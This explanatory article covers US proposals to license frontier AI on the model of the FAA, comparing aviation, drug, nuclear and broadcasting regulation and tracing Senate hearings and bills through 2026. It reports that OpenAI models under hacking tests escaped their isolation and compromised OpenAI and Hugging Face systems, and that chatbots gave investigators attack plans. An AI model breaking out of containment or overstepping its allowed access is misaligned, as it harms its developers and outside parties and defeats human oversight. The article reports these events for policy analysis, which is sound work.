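# Proposals for an FAA-style licensing agency for frontier AI

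## How aviation licensing works, and what licensing an AI model would mean

An "FAA for AI" would be a US federal agency whose permission companies would need before building or releasing the most capable AI models. The United States has no such agency, but executives, senators and scholars have proposed versions of one since the Senate held hearings on AI in 2023. They often cite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a precedent. It approves aircraft designs, factories, individual airplanes, airlines and pilots. The proposals differ widely. Some would license companies, others would test each model, and one would license only the inspectors. Telling them apart requires knowing something about what the FAA does and how companies make and release AI models.

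### How the FAA licenses an airliner

Federal licensing of aviation began with the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on May 20, 1926. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, industry leaders had asked for the law because they thought the airplane would fall short of its commercial promise without federal safety standards. The act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating accidents and, according to an FAA account of the agency's origins, fostering air commerce. By 1958, jet airliners were about to enter service and a series of midair collisions had shown the need for a new law. The Federal Aviation Act of August 23, 1958 repealed the 1926 law and several later ones and, according to the FAA's official history, split their functions between two independent bodies, the Federal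 Aviation Agency and the Civil Aeronautics Board. The agency became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967, when it joined the new Department of Transportation.

The Boeing 787 Dreamliner has been through every part of the present system, including the part for when something goes wrong.

A manufacturer with a new design applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of that design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, from a first briefing to permission for mass production. Early on, the FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that the aircraft has to meet. If a design has features that the general rules weren't written for, the agency writes special conditions, as it did in 2007 for the 787's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer then drafts certification plans, which list the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will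 show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA judges beforehand whether these methods are sound. In the test phase, FAA staff check that the prototypes match the design and oversee the flight tests, and the manufacturer fixes any problems found in testing. Even a variant of an existing airliner takes many test flights. Boeing (2026) counted nearly 1,000 for the 737-10, which the FAA certified in 2026.

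An applicant who meets the rules has a right to the certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the FAA "shall issue" it if it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. The agency has discretion in writing the standards and judging the evidence, but it cannot reject a compliant airplane because it thinks airlines already have enough airplanes.

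The 787 received its type certificate on August 26, 2011, at a ceremony at Boeing's plant in Everett, Washington. The FAA's administrator also presented an amended production certificate there (Boeing, 2011). A production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building copies of an aircraft. *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (AviationPros, 2011) reports that FAA inspectors reviewed Boeing's quality system before the agency granted the production certificate.

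Each finished airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires the FAA to find that the airplane conforms to the approved design and is in condition for safe operation. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company that holds a production certificate can obtain airworthiness certificates for the airplanes it builds "without further showing", so confidence in each airplane depends heavily on confidence in the factory.

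Under the U.S. Code, an airline that buys a certified 787 still needs an air carrier operating certificate before it can sell tickets. The FAA issues one after investigating whether the airline has the right equipment and can operate safely, and the certificate names the places and airways the airline may serve. Pilots, mechanics and other "airmen" also need certificates. They must show that they have the qualifications and physical fitness for a specific job, and the FAA can require periodic examinations as a condition of the certificate. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* lists nine kinds of certificate in all, including ones for airports and navigation facilities. It also allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates to qualified private people, who may work for the manufacturer.

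All this amounts to licensing because a separate section of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions and exemption*, makes it illegal to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, to work as an airman without an airman certificate, or to run an air carrier without an operating certificate. The section does not prohibit designing an aircraft without a type certificate, so Boeing could design the 787 and build prototypes as it liked. But no 787 could get an ordinary airworthiness certificate, which it needed to carry passengers, unless it matched an approved design.

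The FAA may reinspect an aircraft or a manufacturer at any time, and may amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if safety and the public interest require it. The holder normally gets notice and a chance to answer, and can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body. An appeal puts the FAA's order on hold unless the agency declares an emergency. Under the U.S. Code, the holder then has 48 hours to contest the emergency, and the board has five days to rule on it. The board has 60 days to decide the appeal itself, and either side may then be able to go to court.

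Revocation is a drastic response to a defect in a fleet, and the FAA more often issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service. Under federal regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*), the agency issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Anyone who flies without complying breaks the law on every flight. An operator may propose another fix but needs the FAA's approval to use it.

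The 787 needed such an order within seventeen months of certification. On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston, and a mechanic found flames at the battery of the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* records that no passengers or crew were aboard. Nine days later, a battery problem forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. That day the FAA grounded the U.S. 787 fleet until operators could demonstrate that the batteries were safe, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA regulators ground all Boeing 787 Dreamliners* (2013). The FAA's order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), required changes to the battery system. In April the FAA replaced it with a second directive of the same title, which required battery enclosures and other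 fixes. The 787 kept its type certificate and returned to service.

The NTSB, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not write aviation rules or certify aircraft, examined why the batteries had failed. Because it is independent of the FAA, it can criticize the FAA. Its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire*, adopted in November 2014, traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one battery cell that spread heat to neighboring cells. FlightGlobal reported that the board blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for missing the deficiency during type certification. The special conditions of 2007 had not been enough, but later checks caught the problem that the design approval had missed. They could do so because the FAA kept its power over the 787 after approving it.

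### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token, or fragment of text, through trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. The developer then trains the model to be useful. People or other models grade its answers, it attempts coding and mathematics problems with checkable solutions, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers don't write the model's behavior by hand, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it.

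Those tests include exam-style questions and staged tasks that check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers also ask staff and outsiders to attack the model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Staff may be using the model in their own work well before its public release.

Many developers release a model by keeping its weights on servers they control and selling access through an app or a programming interface, so they can still alter the model or switch it off. Others publish the weights. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and no one can recall it. Either way, another company, called the deployer, may build the model into a product, such as a tool for summarizing medical records, though the developer and deployer are often the same company. Models also keep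 changing after release. A developer may train the weights further, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, connect the model to new tools or let it compute longer before answering, and any of these can change what the system can do.

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a test for which ones those are, preferably one that a company can apply before it has built anything. Many have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for the present type of model is:

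training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight when the model makes a prediction and four more when the algorithm works out the correction. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in California's 2025 law, SB 53. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26.

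Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can work it out from its plans and an inspector can check it against records of chips and electricity. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 excludes university laboratories and most start-ups. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, but the link is not fixed. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold today may match one that was well above it two years ago. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers. They can also give a model more time to compute each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Some laws therefore add other tests. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European Commission can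 designate models below the EU's compute threshold.

### A license and the weaker duties

People on every side of the debate use "licensing", "certification" and "oversight" loosely, and a proposal that sounds like FAA licensing may require much less. A good way to sort proposals is by whether a company that has met its requirements may proceed if the authority never responds.

| Duty | What the company must do | If the authority never responds |
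|---|---|---|
| Registration | Notify the authority of its existence or of a model | The company may go ahead |
| Disclosure | Publish or hand over information, such as safety plans and test results | The company may go ahead |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its conduct or its claims | The company may go ahead, unless a permission depends on the audit |
| Pre-release approval | Get clearance for a particular model before releasing it | Release remains illegal |
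| License | Hold permission to carry on the activity at all | The activity remains illegal |

The EU's AI Act imposes a registration duty of this sort, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks when its model crosses the compute threshold. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, under which large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Companies that ignore either law can face penalties, but neither law requires approval before release. A scheme between registration and licensing might require a developer to give notice and then wait a set period, such as 60 days, during which the agency could object. If the agency was too slow or short of staff to object in time, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas an FAA certificate requires someone to make a positive finding.

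A license usually attaches to a company or person and continues until it lapses or the authority withdraws it, while a pre-release approval covers one model. Congress could adopt either without the other. It could let licensed developers release any model they like, or require unlicensed developers to get approval for each model. Calling a document a "certificate" does not establish its legal status, since a private laboratory can issue one that has no legal effect.

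Some proposals would require companies to hold a federal license, which the agency could revoke, to train or release models above some threshold. A narrower proposal would have the government, or a body it recognizes, test each frontier model before release and block the ones that fail. The FRONTIER Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would instead have the government license private inspectors, called independent verification organizations, to assess the largest developers. Opponents of requiring permission before release would rely on some mix of existing law, disclosure rules and lawsuits.

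## The 2023 Senate hearings and the choice among aviation, drugs, nuclear power and broadcasting as models

The idea of licensing AI companies got its first prominent hearing in Congress on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law to consider licensing companies like his own. The subcommittee held further hearings on the subject on July 25 and September 12. Over the three hearings, senators and witnesses compared AI with drugs, cars, nuclear reactors, atomic bombs and airplanes. Airplanes came up late and briefly, and in May supporters of licensing talked about nuclear plants and new drugs.

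### What the witnesses proposed in May

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

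Altman did not think the models of 2023 needed licensing. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without a licensing scheme, and Altman agreed. He wanted licensing for what might come later, as companies approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would define the systems it covered. Altman said that training compute would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behavior, or helping to create new biological agents. But a developer may not know that a model has crossed a capability threshold until after training, which is too late to require a license to develop it.

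Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, took the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as his model. He told Kennedy that someone outside the company should examine a product before it goes to 100 million people. The developer would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. His example was Auto-GPT, which let AI systems use the internet and write code, and which outside developers had built within weeks of an OpenAI release. Marcus thought an agency should have been satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before such a program was released. He also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them.

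Altman and Marcus agreed readily at the hearing, but their triggers for regulation were far apart. Altman would have regulated according to the power of the model, and Marcus according to the number of people using it. Marcus wanted a review for a release to 100 million people, but was content for a company to try a system on a million, or even ten million, without one. A mediocre model inside a hugely popular app would therefore need Marcus's review but not Altman's license. The reverse would be true of a very powerful model that a company used only in its own laboratory.

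Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed regulating the technology itself and asked for rules on particular uses. Her position softened under questioning, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether there should be an agency, she said, "I don't think so." When he asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she answered that some of them potentially should. Later Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, noted that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized AI agency too. "Oh, absolutely," she said. She still described the agency's job as imposing requirements on uses of the technology, and she did not agree that every powerful model should need a license.

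Graham introduced the comparison to nuclear power, noting that companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a plant and must follow its rules on how to build it. He proposed an agency that could issue AI licenses and take them away, and Altman agreed. Near the end of the hearing, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who planned to reintroduce a bill for a federal digital commission, made the same comparison and added independent testing. Altman called it "a great analogy". Both senators used nuclear power as a model for permission that the government could withdraw, but they did not discuss how long the NRC takes to grant a license or what an applicant has to prove.

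Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman worried that it might slow American companies while China advanced, or impose burdens that OpenAI could carry but a start-up could not. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the companies it is supposed to police. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought federal agencies were usually captured and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, favored regulation but warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientists. He said one could think of five failures for every regulatory success, and the agencies he listed included the FDA.

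Broadcasting hardly came up. Marcus mentioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) among agencies that could respond to AI in some ways, and Hirono asked whether the witnesses had an FCC-like system in mind, but nobody took up the suggestion. Aviation came up even less. Blumenthal mentioned airlines once, as an industry where consolidation had reduced competition.

### The international nuclear agency

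Altman did cite a nuclear agency at the May hearing, as press reports say, but it was a different one from Graham's. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Senate Judiciary Committee, asked how an American agency could deal with AI built abroad. Marcus had already suggested an AI safety organization like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna, as a precedent for international control. He thought the United States had enough power over AI companies and their chip supply chain to set standards that other countries would have to follow.

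CERN does research and does not regulate anyone. The IAEA is closer to what Altman wanted, but it does not license power plants either. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. They use seals, cameras and samples to check a country's declared stocks, and they look for missing amounts as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the IAEA cannot force it to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

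The method works as well as it does because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, detectable and hard to make. Model weights have none of these properties, and a thief can copy them without removing anything, so an inspector could find the original intact and learn nothing about how many copies exist. Advanced chips are a better counterpart to uranium, since few companies can make them and large clusters of them use a lot of power. An IAEA for AI would therefore mostly count chips and inspect data centers, and it would have a better chance of noticing a huge training run than of finding a stolen model. But William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, testified in September that no nation or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development.

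Senators and witnesses also drew comparisons to nuclear weapons when arguing about models with published weights. At the July hearing, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow nuclear bombs to be open source if they were software. This is an argument for restricting access, but not for any particular way an agency should certify a model.

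### Airplanes enter the hearings

At the July 25 hearing, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described near-future models as similar to "cars or airplanes", useful machines that can kill if badly designed or misused (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He said new models should have to pass a set of safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and government national security experts.

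Amodei's chief worry was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity specialists, and they had found that models could supply some of the knowledge missing from textbooks and Google, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill all the gaps within two or three years. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one imposed them. But he said that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, and that regulation without good measurement would be "a rubber stamp".

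Amodei later asked the senators to imagine themselves a few years after the invention of flight, looking at these big machines and wondering which ones would crash. Regulators would need a system they could update as they learned what makes planes safe. This comparison is less reassuring than the one with a modern airliner. Amodei was asking for AI tests within about two years, whereas the government had more than twenty years of flights and crashes to learn from between the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and the start of federal licensing in 1926.

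Blumenthal was the first to mention the FAA itself, as a model for incident reporting rather than licensing. He noted that the FAA collects reports of accidents and incidents, whereas an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses favored a reporting requirement. Congress could adopt this part of aviation regulation without requiring approval for any AI model.

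Bengio called for licenses for people as well as organizations, which would resemble the FAA's certificates for pilots and airlines more than its approval of designs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that safe AI needed the predictability that engineers demand of an airplane's autopilot. His main example of progress in safety, though, was nuclear reactors. He recalled that designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard later rose to a million years and then ten million because engineers came to understand their materials and designs. He thought AI researchers were only beginning to develop a similar understanding. Russell supported licensing but placed more weight on forced recalls. If a system broke certain rules, its developer would have to withdraw it until the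 company could show that the failure would never recur, and the fear of going out of business would push developers to spend more on safety research.

By September 12, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for legislation that included licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development. Introducing the hearing, Gabby Miller of Tech Policy Press listed the merits of a licensing regime first among the topics the senators covered (Miller (2023), in *Transcript*). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed licenses for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he compared this to a driver's license, in that a developer could not make a model available until it had passed "through that gate". He did not want one agency to do everything, and thought the FDA should keep approving drugs and learn to assess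 the AI in them. Smith also wanted to license the companies that run the data centers, according to the law firm Akin (*Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023)).

Blumenthal answered Smith by naming the FAA, the FDA and two consumer agencies. He said all four already had rules for products in which companies would use AI, and that a new oversight body could borrow from those rules. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that companies turn into box-checking, and said they could not replace liability for harm.

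Aviation was not the leading model in 2023. Amodei used it to argue for tests, Blumenthal for incident reports and Russell for predictability, but none of them proposed copying the FAA's system of certificates. Aviation became prominent only later, and by 2026 Amodei was citing the FAA by name to support giving the government power to block unsafe models.

### Four American regulators compared

The FAA, the FDA, the NRC and the FCC all issue permissions that companies legally need, but their requirements differ greatly.

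| | FAA (aircraft) | FDA (drugs) | NRC (reactors) | FCC (broadcasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A new design, and later each airplane built to it | The first trial in people, then sale | Construction, then operation | Use of a radio frequency |
| What the applicant must show | Compliance with each safety rule | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection of the public | That the license would serve the public interest |
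| Main evidence | Tests and analyses by methods the FAA has accepted | Laboratory studies and controlled trials | Engineering and accident analysis, environmental review | Ownership, legal qualifications, interference studies |
| After approval | Airworthiness directives, reinspection, revocation | Side-effect reports, new warnings, further studies, withdrawal | On-site inspectors, event reports, shutdown orders | Renewal every eight years, fines, occasional revocation |
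| Reputation | Excellent airline safety record, damaged by the 737 MAX | Scientifically strong, accused of both delay and laxity | Rigorous, slow and expensive | Technically capable, exposed to politics |

All four models put the initial burden of proof on the applicant, but they differ in how clearly the applicant can tell beforehand what will count as proof. An aircraft manufacturer knows before testing begins. A drug company has to wait for its trial results, and a broadcaster has to meet a "public interest" standard that successive commissions have interpreted differently.

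The FDA is the best model for regulating a product whose makers cannot predict its behavior from its design. Chemists can know a molecule's exact structure without knowing what it will do in a human body, and AI developers have a similar problem with their models. The FDA therefore has companies test drugs on progressively larger groups. A company notifies the agency before its first human trial and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. It typically starts with dozens of people, then tests the drug on up to several hundred and finally on as many as a few thousand before applying to sell it. Marcus's willingness to let a company try a system on a million people before 100 million follows the same logic.

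The analogy weakens after that. A drug has a stated use and a fixed composition, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer may change it next month. A trial also counts side effects in patients who take the drug, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, and the attacker will look for weaknesses that the trial missed. The FDA's record also doesn't settle how strict a regulator should be. AIDS activists protested at its headquarters in 1988 because they thought it was approving drugs too slowly. In 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA had approved in 1999, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

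Nuclear licensing suits dangers that arise before any customer has the product. A reactor can harm people who never agreed to the risk, so the NRC reviews a plant before construction and again before operation, and its rules cover security against theft and sabotage. If a model could escape during training, or spies could steal it from a developer's servers, a review just before public release would come too late. Altman's proposal in May covered development as well as release, which makes it closer to the NRC model than to the FDA-style review Marcus proposed. However, reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a serious accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable rates for AI takeover or a new method of misuse.

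Nuclear licensing is also slow, which is a problem for using it as a model for AI. NuScale, an American company, applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC finished certifying it in January 2023. Frontier AI developers replace their models several times in that many years. Licensing is not the only reason the United States has built few reactors since the 1980s. NuScale and its first customer canceled their plant ten months after certification because of rising costs. Still, a senator who wants the AI industry to grow is unlikely to choose nuclear power as a model.

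The FCC licenses broadcasters because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, a problem that companies releasing AI models do not have. Broadcasting is a closer match for the worries about elections and false information that took up much of the May hearing, but it also shows the hazard of a vague standard in a field that involves speech. In September 2025, ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show hours after the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly pressed broadcasters over Kimmel's remarks. The FCC's system for certifying devices may be more useful to lawmakers working on AI. Before a new phone or wireless router goes on sale, a private body that the FCC recognizes certifies it from laboratory tests of its radio emissions. The government sets the limits and approves the certifiers, but does not have to test every device itself.

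Aviation appeals as a model because the industry became very safe and kept growing. No crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person from February 2009 until January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. Over roughly the same years, the number of passengers on US airlines rose by more than a third. American nuclear plants also have a strong safety record, but their industry stopped expanding decades ago. Safety alone therefore cannot explain why people who want more AI prefer the aviation model, which lets executives call for both regulation and growth.

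The aviation model also has practical features that the other three lack or have in weaker form. One design approval covers thousands of copies, which suits a product that companies can reproduce at will. The separate certificates for makers and operators could carry over to developers and deployers. An order like the one for the 787's batteries could make a developer fix a newly discovered weakness in a model, though the developer could not fix copies of weights that had already been published.

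## The case for licensing developers and their models

The strictest position is that nobody should build or release a frontier model without permission from a federal agency, which would refuse unless the developer showed that the model was safe. Supporters have published several designs since 2023. None goes quite that far, though the earliest come closest. Most later designs give licensing a smaller role or drop it, even as AI incidents have become more serious.

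### The designs of 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's hearings, announced a framework for legislation on September 8, 2023. The outline from Blumenthal's office would require a license for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To qualify, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

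All of these conditions concern the company's procedures. A developer could run an excellent testing program, learn that its model can help an amateur make nerve gas, and still qualify, since the outline sets no level of danger at which the body must refuse a license. Such a license is closer to the FAA's production certificate, which approves a manufacturer's system, than to a type certificate, which approves a design. The outline doesn't mention revocation, though a company that dropped the required programs would presumably lose its license.

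The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed licenses for models like GPT-4 in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). GPT-4 led the field that year, but much smaller models now match it, so a law that still used it as the standard would cover companies far behind the frontier. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), but the bill he and Hawley introduced two years later did not include licensing.

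Microsoft published a more detailed plan, *Governing AI*, in May 2023, nine days after Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing to the Senate. The plan leaves applications mostly to existing law, so a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages would have to follow the usual discrimination rules. But a company would need a license to train a highly capable model and to deploy it. It would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test the model before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way. Microsoft suggested identifying these models by training compute at first, and by their capabilities once researchers had worked out how.

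Microsoft also proposed licensing data centers. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and developers of powerful models would have to use a licensed facility or build one. The idea comes from the rule that banks must verify who their customers are. Operators could help the regulator confirm that a developer had its license, and might report any use of computing power large enough for a major training run. This would make the rest of the scheme easier to enforce, because tens of thousands of chips are harder to hide than a file of weights. In 2024 four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, also included hardware in a plan for federal oversight of the very largest models, according to Senator Reed's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

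Microsoft stood to gain from its plan. It built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models, and a large cloud company would get a data center license more easily than a new competitor. The plan also wouldn't stop a thief from running stolen weights in an unlicensed data center abroad, since running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Microsoft partly acknowledged this gap when it called moving weights across borders "trivial".

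Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the fullest scholarly version of the case. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although authorship did not mean endorsing every claim. The paper proposed considering a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. To get and keep a deployment license, a developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards. It would have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how well people could control it, let outside experts examine the model, match the safeguards to the risk, and repeat the assessment when important new information appeared. An agency could revoke a license for serious enough violations.

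The case for a development license is that a model, like a reactor, can do harm before any customer has it, and its developer may never intend to release it. To get the license, a company might have to secure its weights against theft and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues found a precedent in aviation. A manufacturer needs a special experimental certificate to test-fly a new aircraft and must follow special restrictions, because a prototype can crash into bystanders.

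An AI equivalent of that crash happened in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A development license would have covered these tests, unlike a license required only for public release. An inspector might still have missed the weakness in the isolation that OpenAI's engineers missed.

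In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models then in use justified licensing. They reserved it for activities where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. The evidence of possible harm is stronger now. One example is the Hugging Face break-in. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh 2026) describes another, a November 2026 investigation in which staff of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, posed as attackers. Four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid, and each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain. It is harder to establish that other kinds of regulation are inadequate, because Congress has barely tried them.

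### A testing bill with no pass mark

By 2025 the politics had changed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 with a federal government that now worries about overregulation and opposes state AI laws. On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as a system of government clearance, but its text requires much less.

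S. 2938 would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute would have to take part, starting when they take steps to begin the training run. They would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model, which includes publishing its weights, without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

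The department would test models, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a report on the risks. But the bill sets no passing score and gives the department no power to reject a model. The department could therefore stop a developer that withheld its training data, but not one that handed over everything and whose model failed every test. A developer that had cooperated could release its model even if the department never finished the report. In this respect the bill belongs with audits and disclosure rules, although breaking it carries the same penalty as operating without a license.

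Its sponsors instead wanted test results that would help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and would update it every year until the program ended after seven years. The plan would depend on data about "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines loosely. One kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case of a system behaving contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. A count that combined such lapses with AI systems escaping from a laboratory would not help Congress much.

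The bill has not become law. In August 2026, a member of the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for AI safety laws, still listed it in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* as a measure to watch.

### New agencies, but mostly without licenses

The incidents of 2026 revived the idea of a dedicated regulator. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, called for an AI Regulatory Commission in September, citing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a precedent. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for a body like the NRC. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) outlines a commission that would probably have five members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, write binding rules and impose civil penalties, with review by the courts. It could also issue emergency orders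 against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein was undecided on licensing, writing that the commission "might" have that power and then adding, "This is not clear."

A nuclear plant cannot start up until the NRC agrees, and without that licensing power the NRC would be a very different agency. Under Sunstein's outline for an AI commission, unless Congress added licensing or the commission required approval by rule, a developer could release a model on its own judgment, and the commission would have to find a reason to stop it.

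*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, compares AI to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It proposes that federal agencies and the national laboratories publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards during development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before deployment. Commercial models would not need a license or anyone's approval.

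The framework takes the idea of resident examiners from banks and nuclear plants. In both industries, though, a company needs the government's permission to operate, so it has reason to heed an examiner's objection. The framework says AI examiners would "identify and address" risks, but it doesn't explain what they could do if a developer disagreed and released the model anyway. They would see much more than an outside auditor does, and much earlier, but someone would still need the authority to act on what they saw.

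Advocacy groups have also asked for regulation that stops short of licensing. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other organizations in a letter to the Senate. They called the risks of advanced AI catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and asked for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits.

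### Why supporters want permission to come first

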